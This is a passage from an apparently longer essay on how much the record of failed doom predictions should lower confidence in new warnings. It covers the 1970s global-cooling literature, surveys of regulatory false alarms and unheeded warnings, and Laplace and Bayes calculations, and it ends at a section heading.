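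Other scientists were studying the ice ages, which follow slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues wrote that the trend over the next several thousand years was towards large ice sheets in the northern hemisphere. They added that this forecast left out human effects, such as burning fossil fuels, and applied only to cycles of 20,000 years or longer. A scientist could therefore expect both a warmer world in 2000 and an ice age thousands of years later.

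### Rasool and Schneider's ice age

The scientific paper that critics cite most often is Rasool and Schneider's *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, published in July 1971. It used a model atmosphere with 60 layers to calculate the surface temperature at which the Earth would lose as much heat as it absorbed from the sun. Doubling carbon dioxide raised that temperature by only 0.8°C, and a tenfold increase raised it by no more than 2.5°C, because the gas already absorbed most of the heat at the wavelengths it affects. Each addition of aerosol, however, had a larger effect than the last. Quadrupling the amount of aerosol lowered the temperature by as much as 3.5°C, which Rasool and Schneider believed would be enough to trigger an ice age if it lasted several years.

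The ice age depended on aerosols quadrupling. Rasool and Schneider wrote, without giving a probability, that this could not be ruled out within the next century. They cited a projection that people's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in fifty years, and ended by noting that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then.

Aerosols have come nowhere near quadrupling, partly because governments made power stations and factories clean their smoke. But this probably did not avert an ice age, because the calculation was wrong and four times as much aerosol would probably not have caused one. Rasool and Schneider themselves noted that they had calculated less than a third as much warming from carbon dioxide as Manabe and Wetherald had. Schneider later explained, in Science News' *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, that aerosols were thick over only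 about a fifth of the planet, and that methane, CFCs and other gases turned out to warm the planet too. By 1975 Schneider's own papers pointed to warming.

### What the magazines printed

On April 28, 1975, *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World", a short article by its science editor, Peter Gwynne. Gwynne reported that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that the cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, and that the resulting famines could be catastrophic. That comes close to a prediction of doom, and it appeared when many readers already expected famine because of population growth. But none of the four scientists Gwynne named offered a forecast, and he also wrote that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling.

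Gwynne returned to the article in Inside Science's *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014). He maintains that several scientists had good reasons to think the climate might be cooling, but admits that he was "over-enthusiastic". Little research supported the prediction about food, and climate science did not justify the link he suggested between cooling and tornadoes. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, told him that articles like his had conflated the temperature records, the aerosols and the orbital cycles. Conflating them makes a measured cooling of a fraction of a degree look like the start of an ice age that is thousands of years away.

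Other magazines printed similar stories, often with qualifications further down. In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age, then explained that it was 200 to 2,000 years away. In 1974 *Time* suggested that strange weather might be a sign of a coming ice age, but the only scientist whose forecast it cited thought the cooling might be temporary. The most extreme version was Lowell Ponte's book *The Cooling* (1976), which warned that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. In its preface, Bryson wrote that he could accept very few of its pages without questions about their accuracy or balance.

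The press did not agree on cooling either. In May 1975 the *New York Times* warned in a headline that major cooling might be ahead, and three months later the same reporter wrote a story headlined "Warming trend seen in climate".

The *Newsweek* article also mentioned a proposal to melt the Arctic ice cap by covering it with black soot. Doing this would have made the later warming worse. Schneider gave more cautious advice in his 1976 book, *The Genesis Strategy*. He predicted neither warming nor cooling, and argued for policies that would help whichever way the climate changed.

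### Counting the papers

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Peterson, Connolley and Fleck surveyed the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 to find out what scientists had thought. They searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for "global temperature", "global warming", "global cooling" and some less direct terms, and followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. They included only papers about climate changes over decades to a century, which excluded papers on the orbital cycles, and they left out newspapers and magazines.

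Most of the papers made no explicit forecast. Since scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing, Peterson and colleagues counted papers that calculated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide as warming papers, and those that calculated the cooling from aerosols as cooling papers. They counted papers as neutral if they predicted no change, discussed both influences without choosing between them, or concluded that nobody knew enough to predict.

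| | Papers | Citations up to 1983 | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 | 12% |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 | 15% |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 | 73% |

Rasool and Schneider's paper accounts for 144 of the 325 citations in the first row, and some of those came from critics. Most of the seven cooling papers were not wrong about the physics. Aerosols do cool the Earth, and by Peterson and colleagues' count, only one of the seven got the direction of an effect wrong.

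The sorting rule makes both sides look surer than they were. Calculating what doubled carbon dioxide would do is not the same as predicting that the world will warm, so the survey's 44 warming papers cannot all be counted as forecasts of warming. The rule treats cooling papers the same way. In a separate 1977 questionnaire, answered after a severe American winter, 24 leading climatologists as a group expected slight warming rather than cooling.

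Peterson told Science News that the result surprised him and his colleagues, because they had heard the claim about global cooling so often that they had "misremembered the tenor of the times".

### The recount

In 2016 Kenneth Richard, of the blog NoTricksZone, published a list of 285 papers that he said showed a cooling consensus. In *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth*, McFarlane (2018) combined that list with the survey's papers, removed those that were irrelevant or outside the survey's dates, and reclassified the rest by whether they expected the recent cooling to continue. He counted 86 cooling papers, 58 neutral ones and 46 warming ones.

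In *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, Kirtley (2018) objects that Richard's list mixes up reports of past cooling with forecasts. One of the papers, as Kirtley describes it, is about mammal migrations and mentions that armadillos had retreated south after a run of cold winters. Another deals with summer temperatures in Indiana. A third is by Hurd Willett, who asks in its title whether an ice age is imminent and answers with "an emphatic NO".

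These are good objections to Richard, but Kirtley wrote six months before McFarlane, who removed many of Richard's papers and moved others out of the cooling category, so McFarlane's recount needs a separate check. McFarlane also reclassified thirteen papers from the original survey, all toward cooling. The middle row below shows the result if all thirteen changes are correct.

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
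|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues' papers, as they sorted them | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| The same papers, as McFarlane sorted them | 14 | 20 | 37 |
| McFarlane's full list | 86 | 58 | 46 |

Even on McFarlane's reading, warming papers outnumber cooling papers in the survey by more than two to one. His cooling majority comes from the 119 papers he added, of which 72 are cooling and 9 are warming. He took 117 of them from Richard's list and intended to add many more through his own search, but found only two. Richard didn't explain how he searched, and he was collecting papers that supported cooling or played down carbon dioxide. Anyone who searches that way will find mostly cooling papers, whatever the rest of the literature contains.

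McFarlane's test also sets no limit on how far ahead a forecast can look. He reports that 30 of his papers mention a possible new ice age, on timescales from a few decades to several millennia. Fifteen of his extra cooling papers come from *Quaternary Research*, a journal on the period of the ice ages. Some of those writers may have expected cooling within a century, but a paper about the next several thousand years should count as neither a cooling nor a warming paper.

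Some of McFarlane's reclassifications are hard to defend. In 1979 Carl Sagan and colleagues estimated that changes in land use might cool the Earth by about 1°C by the end of the next century, "at least partially compensating" for the warming from carbon dioxide. McFarlane counts this as a cooling paper, but that wording leaves open which effect would be larger, so Peterson and colleagues were right to classify the paper as neutral.

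McFarlane has a point about a 1970 paper by George Benton, which Peterson and colleagues counted as a warming paper. Benton calculated that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C by 2000, but he thought that volcanoes were probably having a larger effect than human pollution, so "neutral" is at least as good a description. The survey also missed some cooling papers. Kirtley concedes that it missed one by George Kukla in 1972, which said the Earth might cool by about 1°C in the next hundred years. Because Peterson and colleagues followed up references by hand, nobody can repeat their search exactly.

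Critics also doubt their impartiality. Fleck and Connolley wrote in 2008 that Connolley had already spent years rebutting the claim about global cooling. That is a reason to check the survey, which McFarlane could do because it lists every paper and its classification. His corrections make the result less lopsided but don't reverse it.

In *A Skeptic’s Response to Marc Defant’s Call for Us to Be Skeptical*, Bernstein (2026) objects to Defant's list because global cooling was never the scientific consensus. Defant (2026) replies in *Evidence and the Trade-offs of Environmental Policy* that he had said so himself, and that his subject was alarms, whether or not most scientists shared them. That is a reasonable way to write a history of alarms, but the entry then records what magazines printed and can't be used to show that climate scientists as a group made a failed forecast. Other entries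 on such lists need the same check, because editors choosing stories and critics choosing failed predictions both have reasons to prefer the most dramatic version.

The quotations need checking too. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, leading into the next glacial age. He left out the rest of the sentence, which put that glacial age "some 20,000 years from now". The report's next sentence said human interference might already have put the climate on a different path.

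### How the question was settled

The ratio of warming to cooling papers, 44 to 7 overall, rose during the 1970s. Up to 1974 the survey has 13 warming papers, 10 neutral ones and 5 cooling ones, so fewer than half pointed to warming. From 1975 to 1979 it has 31 warming, 10 neutral and 2 cooling. Richard cites a 1985 article by Stewart and Glantz, who wrote that in the early 1970s the prevailing view was that another ice age was coming. The survey doesn't support that, but it doesn't show a consensus on warming in those years either, and in 1972 nobody yet knew which pollutant would have the larger effect on temperature.

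Scientists were already predicting warming before the temperature began to rise, contrary to May's suggestion that they predicted cooling while the world cooled and warming once it warmed. May dates the start of the rise to around 1977, but the survey has 11 warming papers and only one cooling paper from 1975 and 1976. In August 1975, a little over three months after the *Newsweek* article, the geochemist Wallace Broecker argued in *Climatic change* that, if man-made dust was unimportant, the cooling would give way to a pronounced warming within a decade or so. He was partly lucky, because he expected a natural cooling cycle to end on a schedule that later research did not confirm, but he was right that warming from carbon dioxide would outweigh the natural cooling.

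The 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali helped to settle the question. It threw a large quantity of aerosols into the air, and the Earth cooled for a while afterwards. In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues simulated the eruption in a climate model, which reproduced the size and timing of the cooling. This let them check how strongly aerosols cool the Earth, and they concluded that greenhouse gases had become the stronger influence. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council estimated, in a report that did not mention an ice age, that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

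Measured temperatures did affect how readily people accepted the theory. In 1981 Hansen and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty in accepting it had been the lack of observed warming as carbon dioxide rose. They reported that the Earth had warmed by 0.2°C since the mid-1960s, and correctly predicted that the effect of carbon dioxide would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century.

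McFarlane argues that if climate scientists were wrong in the 1970s, they could be wrong now. They could be, but their uncertainty in 1972 is poor evidence for that. Researchers were then unsure how strongly aerosols cool the Earth compared with how strongly carbon dioxide warms it, and they had largely answered that question by 1979.

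## How often warnings prove false when cases are collected systematically

Global cooling is on the usual list of failed predictions because people compiled that list by looking for failures. Few researchers have tried to collect warnings more systematically. The share they found to be false alarms ranges from about 5% to more than 40%, mostly because they counted different things.

### What a list of failures contains

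*Wrong Again* (2019), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reproduces newspaper clippings of 29 predictions made since 1967. Its compilers, named by The Washington Times (2019) as Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy, conclude that none of the apocalyptic predictions that have fallen due came true. They collected only failures, so this result was inevitable. Hugo (2022), in *Many climate predictions do come true*, gives the pace of global warming as an example of a successful prediction that such a list leaves out.

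Taking every third entry, starting with the first, gives a sample of ten that nobody has picked for effect.

| Prediction, as the heading has it | Speaker | Harm | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967: famine by 1975 | Paul Ehrlich, biologist | Mass starvation | Failed |
| 1970: water rationing in America by 1974, food rationing by 1980 | Ehrlich | Hardship | Failed |
| 1974: new ice age coming fast | A newspaper | An ice age | Failed |
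| 1976: *The Cooling* | Lowell Ponte, writer | Billions of deaths | Failed |
| 1988: more regional drought in the 1990s | James Hansen, climate scientist | Poor harvests | Failed in the Midwest |
| 1989: seas will "obliterate" nations by 2000 | Noel Brown, UN official | Loss of whole countries | Not yet due |
| 2000: children won't know what snow is | David Viner, climate scientist | Less snow | Exaggerated |
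| 2008: Arctic ice-free by 2018 | James Hansen | Loss of summer sea ice | Right in kind, wrong in date |
| 2009: 50 days to save the planet | Gordon Brown, British prime minister | Unspecified catastrophe | Impossible to score |
| 2013: Arctic ice-free by 2016 | A US Navy scientist | Loss of summer sea ice | Right in kind, wrong in date |

Scientists made six of the ten predictions, but four of those six came from Ehrlich and Hansen, so the list contains fewer independent failures than it seems to. Only the famine prediction and the one in Ponte's book plainly forecast mass death, though the prediction of an ice age arguably does too. Ebell and Milloy respond to Hansen's drought forecast by writing that the last really dry year in the Midwest was 1988. They overlook the severe drought of 2012, although that drought doesn't support Hansen's forecast, which was about the 1990s.

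The entry on Noel Brown is a misreading. He told the Associated Press that nations could vanish if people did not reverse the warming trend by 2000, so 2000 was the deadline for acting. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) traces his remarks to studies that looked as far ahead as 2100. But those studies contained no ten-year deadline, so he was exaggerating too. Gordon Brown's fifty days were the time left before a climate conference in Copenhagen.

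Some entries outside the sample omit the conditions attached to the original predictions. According to the list, Ehrlich said in 1969 that everyone would disappear in a cloud of blue steam by 1989. *Idiotic Environmental Predictions* (Williams, 2019), a column that praises the list, quotes more of the sentence, including the words "unless we're extremely lucky". Another entry gives a prediction that New York's West Side Highway would be under water by 2019. It comes from a 1988 conversation in which the journalist Bob Reiss asked Hansen to imagine the view from his office. According to Skeptical Science's *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway*, Reiss had asked about a time 40 years ahead, with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, but misremembered it as 20 years when he spoke to a reporter in 2001. The entry's heading gives 30 years, which matches neither version.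 A sceptical reader of that page doubts that anyone mentioned doubled carbon dioxide in 1988, because doubling in 40 years would have required it to build up more than three times as fast as it was at the time. Either way, the 40-year version can't be judged before 2028.

Seven of the list's 29 entries are about cooling, which most climate papers of the 1970s did not forecast. The list also includes ozone loss and acid rain, but omits the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals and the cuts in emissions that cause acid rain.

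Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now* (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their deadlines, and all 48 had failed. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a count of doom predictions. But Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mention uncertainty are less visible online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people do. A collection of forecasts taken from the news will therefore include too many confident ones, and confident forecasts with near deadlines are the easiest to get wrong.

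### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of environmental regulation often say that governments waste money on imaginary dangers. The largest study of false alarms, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), tested this claim. (Steffen Foss Hansen is a Danish environmental researcher, not the climate scientist.) *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes the study in more detail for the European Environment Agency.

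They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A few writers supplied most of them. Twenty-eight came from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, an American Council on Science and Health pamphlet by Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon, and fifteen came from a book by Milloy, who later helped compile *Wrong Again*.

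Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where available, then on national reviews, then on journals. Their table of cases adds up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
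| Real risk | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The swine flu epidemic feared in 1976 never came, and the warning was the most expensive of the four false positives. In January of that year, a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain known to scientists had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but his colleagues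 never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in some of them. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases and six deaths, and the government suspended the program.

Ford's decision was still defensible. Vaccinations, lawsuits and compensation cost roughly $225 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. By the cost-loss rule, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 6%, or about 12% if the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss.

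The other false positives did less harm. In 1977 the American government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that turned out not to matter in people. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra corn in case the previous year's blight returned. It returned but did much less damage. For about twenty years, regulators also held back approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria, partly because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young.

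Four out of 88 is 4.5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with harmful failures to act. The figure can't support that conclusion because it measures how often critics of regulation could prove their accusations by Hansen and Tickner's standard. An estimate of how often warnings are false would have to include warnings nobody complained about, which would presumably lower the rate, and false alarms that led to no regulation, which would raise it. Several of the eleven unregulated alarms were plainly false, including those about the vaccine and about coffee and pancreatic cancer.

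The study does show that lists of false alarms need checking. The two sides sometimes cite the same sources. *Wrong Again* dismisses the acid rain warnings, citing an American research program's 1990 findings. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk, citing the same program's 1996 assessment, which found that most forests were unharmed but some high mountain spruce and fir forests had suffered.

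### Cox's objection and a stricter count

The statistician and risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the idea was excellent but poorly executed. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objects that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance when a company had contaminated its own product, when scientists knew of no safe dose, or when a study had found a statistical association that might not be causal. They also treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Cox argues that even a nonexistent risk can count as real under these criteria.

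The published definitions support him. A case counted as a "real risk" if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, but as a false positive only if there was strong evidence of no harm, which is hard to get. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which requires similar evidence, had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

Suppose that a risk counts as real only if researchers have shown harm at the levels people or wildlife actually met. About seventeen of the 28 real risks would pass, among them ozone loss, air pollution, passive smoking and the diet drug fen-phen, which damaged heart valves. Ten would become undecided:

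- Agent Orange
- dioxin
- asbestos in schools
- benzene in Perrier water
- traces of the hormone DES in beef
- homocysteine as a cause of clogged arteries
- monosodium glutamate
- the polluted towns of Love Canal and Times Beach
- abandoned waste sites generally

The eleventh case also looks like a false positive, which would bring the total to five. In 1998 authorities in Sydney told about three million people to boil their water because of parasites, but no rise in illness followed. Specialists would dispute several of these classifications.

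| | Hansen and Tickner | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 28 | 17 |
| Undecided | 32 | 42 |
| False positive | 4 | 5 |
| False share of the decided cases | 13% | 23% |

Cox's objection mostly moves cases from "real" to "undecided", so it doesn't show that false alarms are common. But the undecided cases now outnumber the decided ones by almost two to one, so the false share could be anywhere from 8%, if all of them turned out to be real, to 73%, if all of them turned out to be false.

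Hansen and Tickner's undecided cases are unlikely to all turn out the same way. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that case is probably a false alarm. But the undecided cases also include mad cow disease and its human form, which had killed more than 170 people in Britain by the time Hansen and Tickner's chapter came out.

### Warnings chosen before the verdict

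Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had a better sample. For Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he took 31 public controversies about technology and health, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a book that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. Because Lawless chose them before much of the evidence was in, he couldn't have picked them for how they ended. They include thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, X-rays and oral contraceptives, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*

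Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%. With only 31 cases, that figure is consistent with a true rate for such controversies anywhere between about 26% and 59%.

He then looked for features that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the time. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own rather than amid news of other dangers. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

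These tendencies have notable exceptions. J.W. Anderson, reviewing the book for Resources for the Future, whose press published it, points out that Rachel Carson's warning about DDT fails both tests. She was writing as a journalist, not as a working scientist, and her readers were already thinking about the thalidomide disaster and a false alarm about contaminated cranberries. Some of Mazur's patterns could also be coincidences because there are so few cases, and nobody seems to have tested them on another set of warnings.

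Mazur's verdicts also conflict with Hansen and Tickner's. They cite his book for eight of their 88 alleged false alarms, but accept only the corn blight as a false alarm. They classify two of the other seven, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. Reclassifying both would lower Mazur's false alarm rate from 42% to 35%. They attribute the remaining five, including the cranberries, to absent regulation, trade-offs, narrow definitions or unsettled evidence. Much of the gap between 4.5% and 42% therefore comes from differences in what counted as a false alarm.

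### Warnings that went unheeded

Mazur's sample comes from Lawless's book, which includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it could easily miss correct warnings that people ignored for decades. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected such cases. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

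Asbestos is the worst of these cases. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its sharp dust was harming workers. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient whose lungs had been destroyed by the dust. The patient had said he was the last survivor of ten men in his workroom. By 1930 government investigators had found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. In the 2010s about 2,500 people in Britain were still dying each year of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos that usually takes decades to appear.

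The warning about leaded petrol was unusually exact. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive died of lead poisoning. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead from exhausts would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee studied 252 men for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research. The government then left that research largely to the industry. The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters.

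Some warnings about pandemics have proved false and others true. The 1976 warning about swine flu was a false alarm. In 2005 a senior UN official said that a bird flu pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people, and none came. The swine flu of 2009 spread around the world but killed perhaps 300,000 people, far fewer than health officials had feared. In September 2019 an international panel of health experts warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill tens of millions and that the world was not prepared. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. Ignoring the 2019 warning because of the earlier three would have been a serious mistake.

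Lists of ignored warnings have the same flaw as *Wrong Again*. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy published a book of such warnings, *Warnings*, in 2017. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill in picking warnings worth investigating but isn't convinced that they explained how they did it.

### From health hazards to the end of civilization

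Mazur's 42% is the best available estimate of how often public alarms about health hazards prove false, but it does not apply to forecasts like Hubinger's. A health warning usually concerns something people are already eating, breathing or working with. Researchers can eventually find out whether it was right by comparing people with more exposure to people with less, but a catastrophe that would happen once, to everyone, leaves no comparison group.

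These studies also use "valid" in a much weaker sense. Mazur, like Hansen and Tickner, asks whether a hazard exists, so a warning about one that kills a few hundred people counts as valid, whereas a doom prediction is about the size of the harm. By their test, Ehrlich could get credit for a valid warning because hunger was real and killed millions, even though his forecast was about a hundred times too high. The same difference explains how Hansen and Tickner can count acid rain and ozone loss as real risks while Ebell and Milloy count them as failed predictions. Of the 88 cases, only ozone loss, global warming and the 1976 flu come near the scale of a doom prediction. Hansen and Tickner count the first two as real and the flu as a false positive, but three cases are too few to calculate a rate from.

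A better dataset would start with a fixed set of sources from, say, 1950 to 2000, such as particular newspapers, scientific journals and records of parliamentary hearings. Researchers would draw forecasts at random from these sources, including forecasts that nobody remembers. Peterson and colleagues did something like this for global cooling when they searched journals for set terms and listed every paper they found. The sample should also include reassuring forecasts, so that researchers can compare how often alarmed and calm people are wrong.

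People who didn't know the outcomes would then record each forecast's severity, deadline, probability and conditions, and who made it. Ten forecasts from Ehrlich would count as one forecaster's record, not as ten independent failures. Other researchers would find out what people had done in response. Two teams, ideally with opposite sympathies, would estimate how likely the harm would have been if nobody had acted, instead of labelling each danger "real" or "false". They might give ozone loss 95% and the death of West Germany's forests 10%. The average would be an estimate of how often the danger was real, and the gap between the teams would show how much that estimate depended on who was judging.

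A systematic study of doom predictions would need many more cases than anyone has collected. If one prediction in fifty were right, a sample would need about 150 independent predictions to have a 95% chance of including at least one correct one. There may not be that many with a stated deadline and severity. The study also couldn't include a correct forecast of human extinction, so its results would be most useful for judging forecasts of famine, war, pandemic and economic collapse.

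## How far a count of failures should move a probability

Suppose researchers did collect a fair sample of doom predictions, and all of them had failed. The next one could still come true, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of how likely that is.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it out for events whose underlying chance nobody knows. Assume that every prediction has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that before looking at any cases you think each value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of failures counts heavily against large values of *p*. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives the chance that the next prediction comes true:

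∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

| Failures, with no successes | Chance for the next prediction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 999,998 | One in a million |

Under Laplace's rule of succession, Rode and Fischbeck's 48 expired climate forecasts, all of which failed, give the next forecast a 2% chance of coming true. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list, which has 30 predictions according to a news item about it, *Goose eggs*, would give 3.1%. But the rule works only if a success would have been counted too, and the institute was collecting failures.

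No realistic count of failed predictions lowers the estimate to anywhere near one in a million. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Even if a thousand of their prophecies belonged in the same class as forecasts about technology, the estimate would fall only to about 0.1%. Someone could justify an estimate of one in a million only with knowledge of the danger itself, such as astronomers gain by tracking an asteroid's orbit.

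With no cases to go on, Laplace's formula gives a prediction of doom a probability of 1/2, which is higher than almost anyone would give the first one they heard. The variant that Freitas-Groff used for inventions, 1/(2 + 2*n*), starts with more weight on very small and very large chances, and after 50 failures it gives 1.0%, compared with 1.9% from Laplace's formula. Someone who started at 2%, and held that opinion as firmly as if they had seen one success and 49 failures, would also be at 1% after another 50 failures. The starting assumption can therefore change the answer by a factor of about two, and by much more if someone starts out nearly certain.

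A run of failures can also be luck. If 6% of such predictions were correct, 50 in a row would still fail about one time in twenty.

### Failures that are really one failure

Laplace's rule treats each prediction as a separate test, but many of the famous predictions are not separate. FEE, an American free-market foundation, published a list of failed predictions made around the first Earth Day, in 1970. The fourth and fifth entries are both predictions by Ehrlich that enormous numbers of people would die, made within a year or so of each other. Once the first had failed, the second was almost certain to fail too.

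Different forecasters can also fail for the same reason, and counting their failures separately then overstates the evidence. Ehrlich, Raymond Ewell and Louis Bean all expected India's harvests to fall far short of the country's needs, and the same short-stalked wheat proved all three wrong.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. Suppose forecasts come in groups of *m*, and let *r* measure how closely the outcomes within a group go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Then *n* forecasts are worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 50 failures in groups of five:

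| How closely outcomes go together (*r*) | Independent failures | Chance for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | About 17 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 8.3% |

The correction was designed for averages, and nobody has measured *r* for doom predictions, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, a critic with 50 clippings may have the equivalent of only ten or twenty independent cases. Agreement among people who are worried should be discounted for the same reason. Hubinger and Marks work for the same company and know the same research, so their two warnings are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

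### What a warning adds

So far the calculation has ignored everything about the next prediction except that it is a prediction of doom. In practice, people usually have some opinion about a technology before anyone warns them about it, and they want to know how much the warning should change that opinion.

Bayes' rule answers this most simply in terms of odds. A 2% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The rule is

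odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable a warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose people raise the alarm in 90% of cases where the danger is real and in 30% of cases where the technology is harmless. The ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 49, and the chance of danger rises from 2% to 5.8%.

If a study of the record found that people raise the alarm about 60% of harmless technologies, twice the earlier estimate, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and a warning would raise the chance of danger to only 3.0%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary technologies, of which 20 are dangerous. The last column is for a society that warns about nearly everything.

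| | Alarm over 30% of harmless technologies | Alarm over 60% | Alarm over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with a warning | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless, with a warning | 294 | 588 | 882 |
| Share of warnings that are false alarms | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 5.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

False alarms make a warning weaker evidence, but in this model they never push the estimate below the starting 2%. In the middle column, 97% of warnings are false, yet a warning still raises the chance of danger from 2% to 3%.

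It is hard to put real numbers into the table. Measured false-alarm rates, such as Mazur's 42%, are the share of *warnings* that proved false. To calculate the likelihood ratio, we need the share of *harmless technologies* that somebody warned about. That would require a list of all the technologies that worried nobody, such as zips and ballpoint pens, and no one has compiled one.

The ratio also depends on who gives the warning. By 2018 Ehrlich was calling the collapse of civilization a "near certainty" within decades. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a blog post on his record, says that his past errors don't make him wrong now, but are a reason for scepticism because he may still be relying on the same false premises. Ehrlich would probably have issued that warning whether or not collapse was coming, so his ratio is close to 1 and his warning should barely change your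 estimate. If Pinker announced that AI was likely to kill everyone, the ratio would be much higher.

### When the record can lower the estimate

The calculation took the 2% for granted. If the record also bears on that starting figure, it can push the final answer below 2%.

Suppose you think it equally likely that 0.5% or 3.5% of new technologies are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Your estimate for the next technology is the average, 2%. Then you learn that none of the last hundred technologies was dangerous. That would happen 61% of the time if the rate were 0.5%, but only 3% of the time if it were 3.5%. That makes the lower rate about 96% likely, and your estimate for the next technology drops to about 0.6%. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises it only to about 1%, half your original estimate.

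This is the critics' best case, and the arithmetic is sound. But the estimate fell because the technologies were harmless, not because people had been wrong to worry about them, so a list of failed predictions is the wrong thing to count. The numbers are also so small that how you classify one or two averted disasters determines whether the record is reassuring. If two of the hundred technologies were real dangers that people dealt with in time, as CFCs were, the higher rate becomes the more likely one, and the estimate for the next technology rises to about 2.6%.

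### Scoring a forecast of 10%

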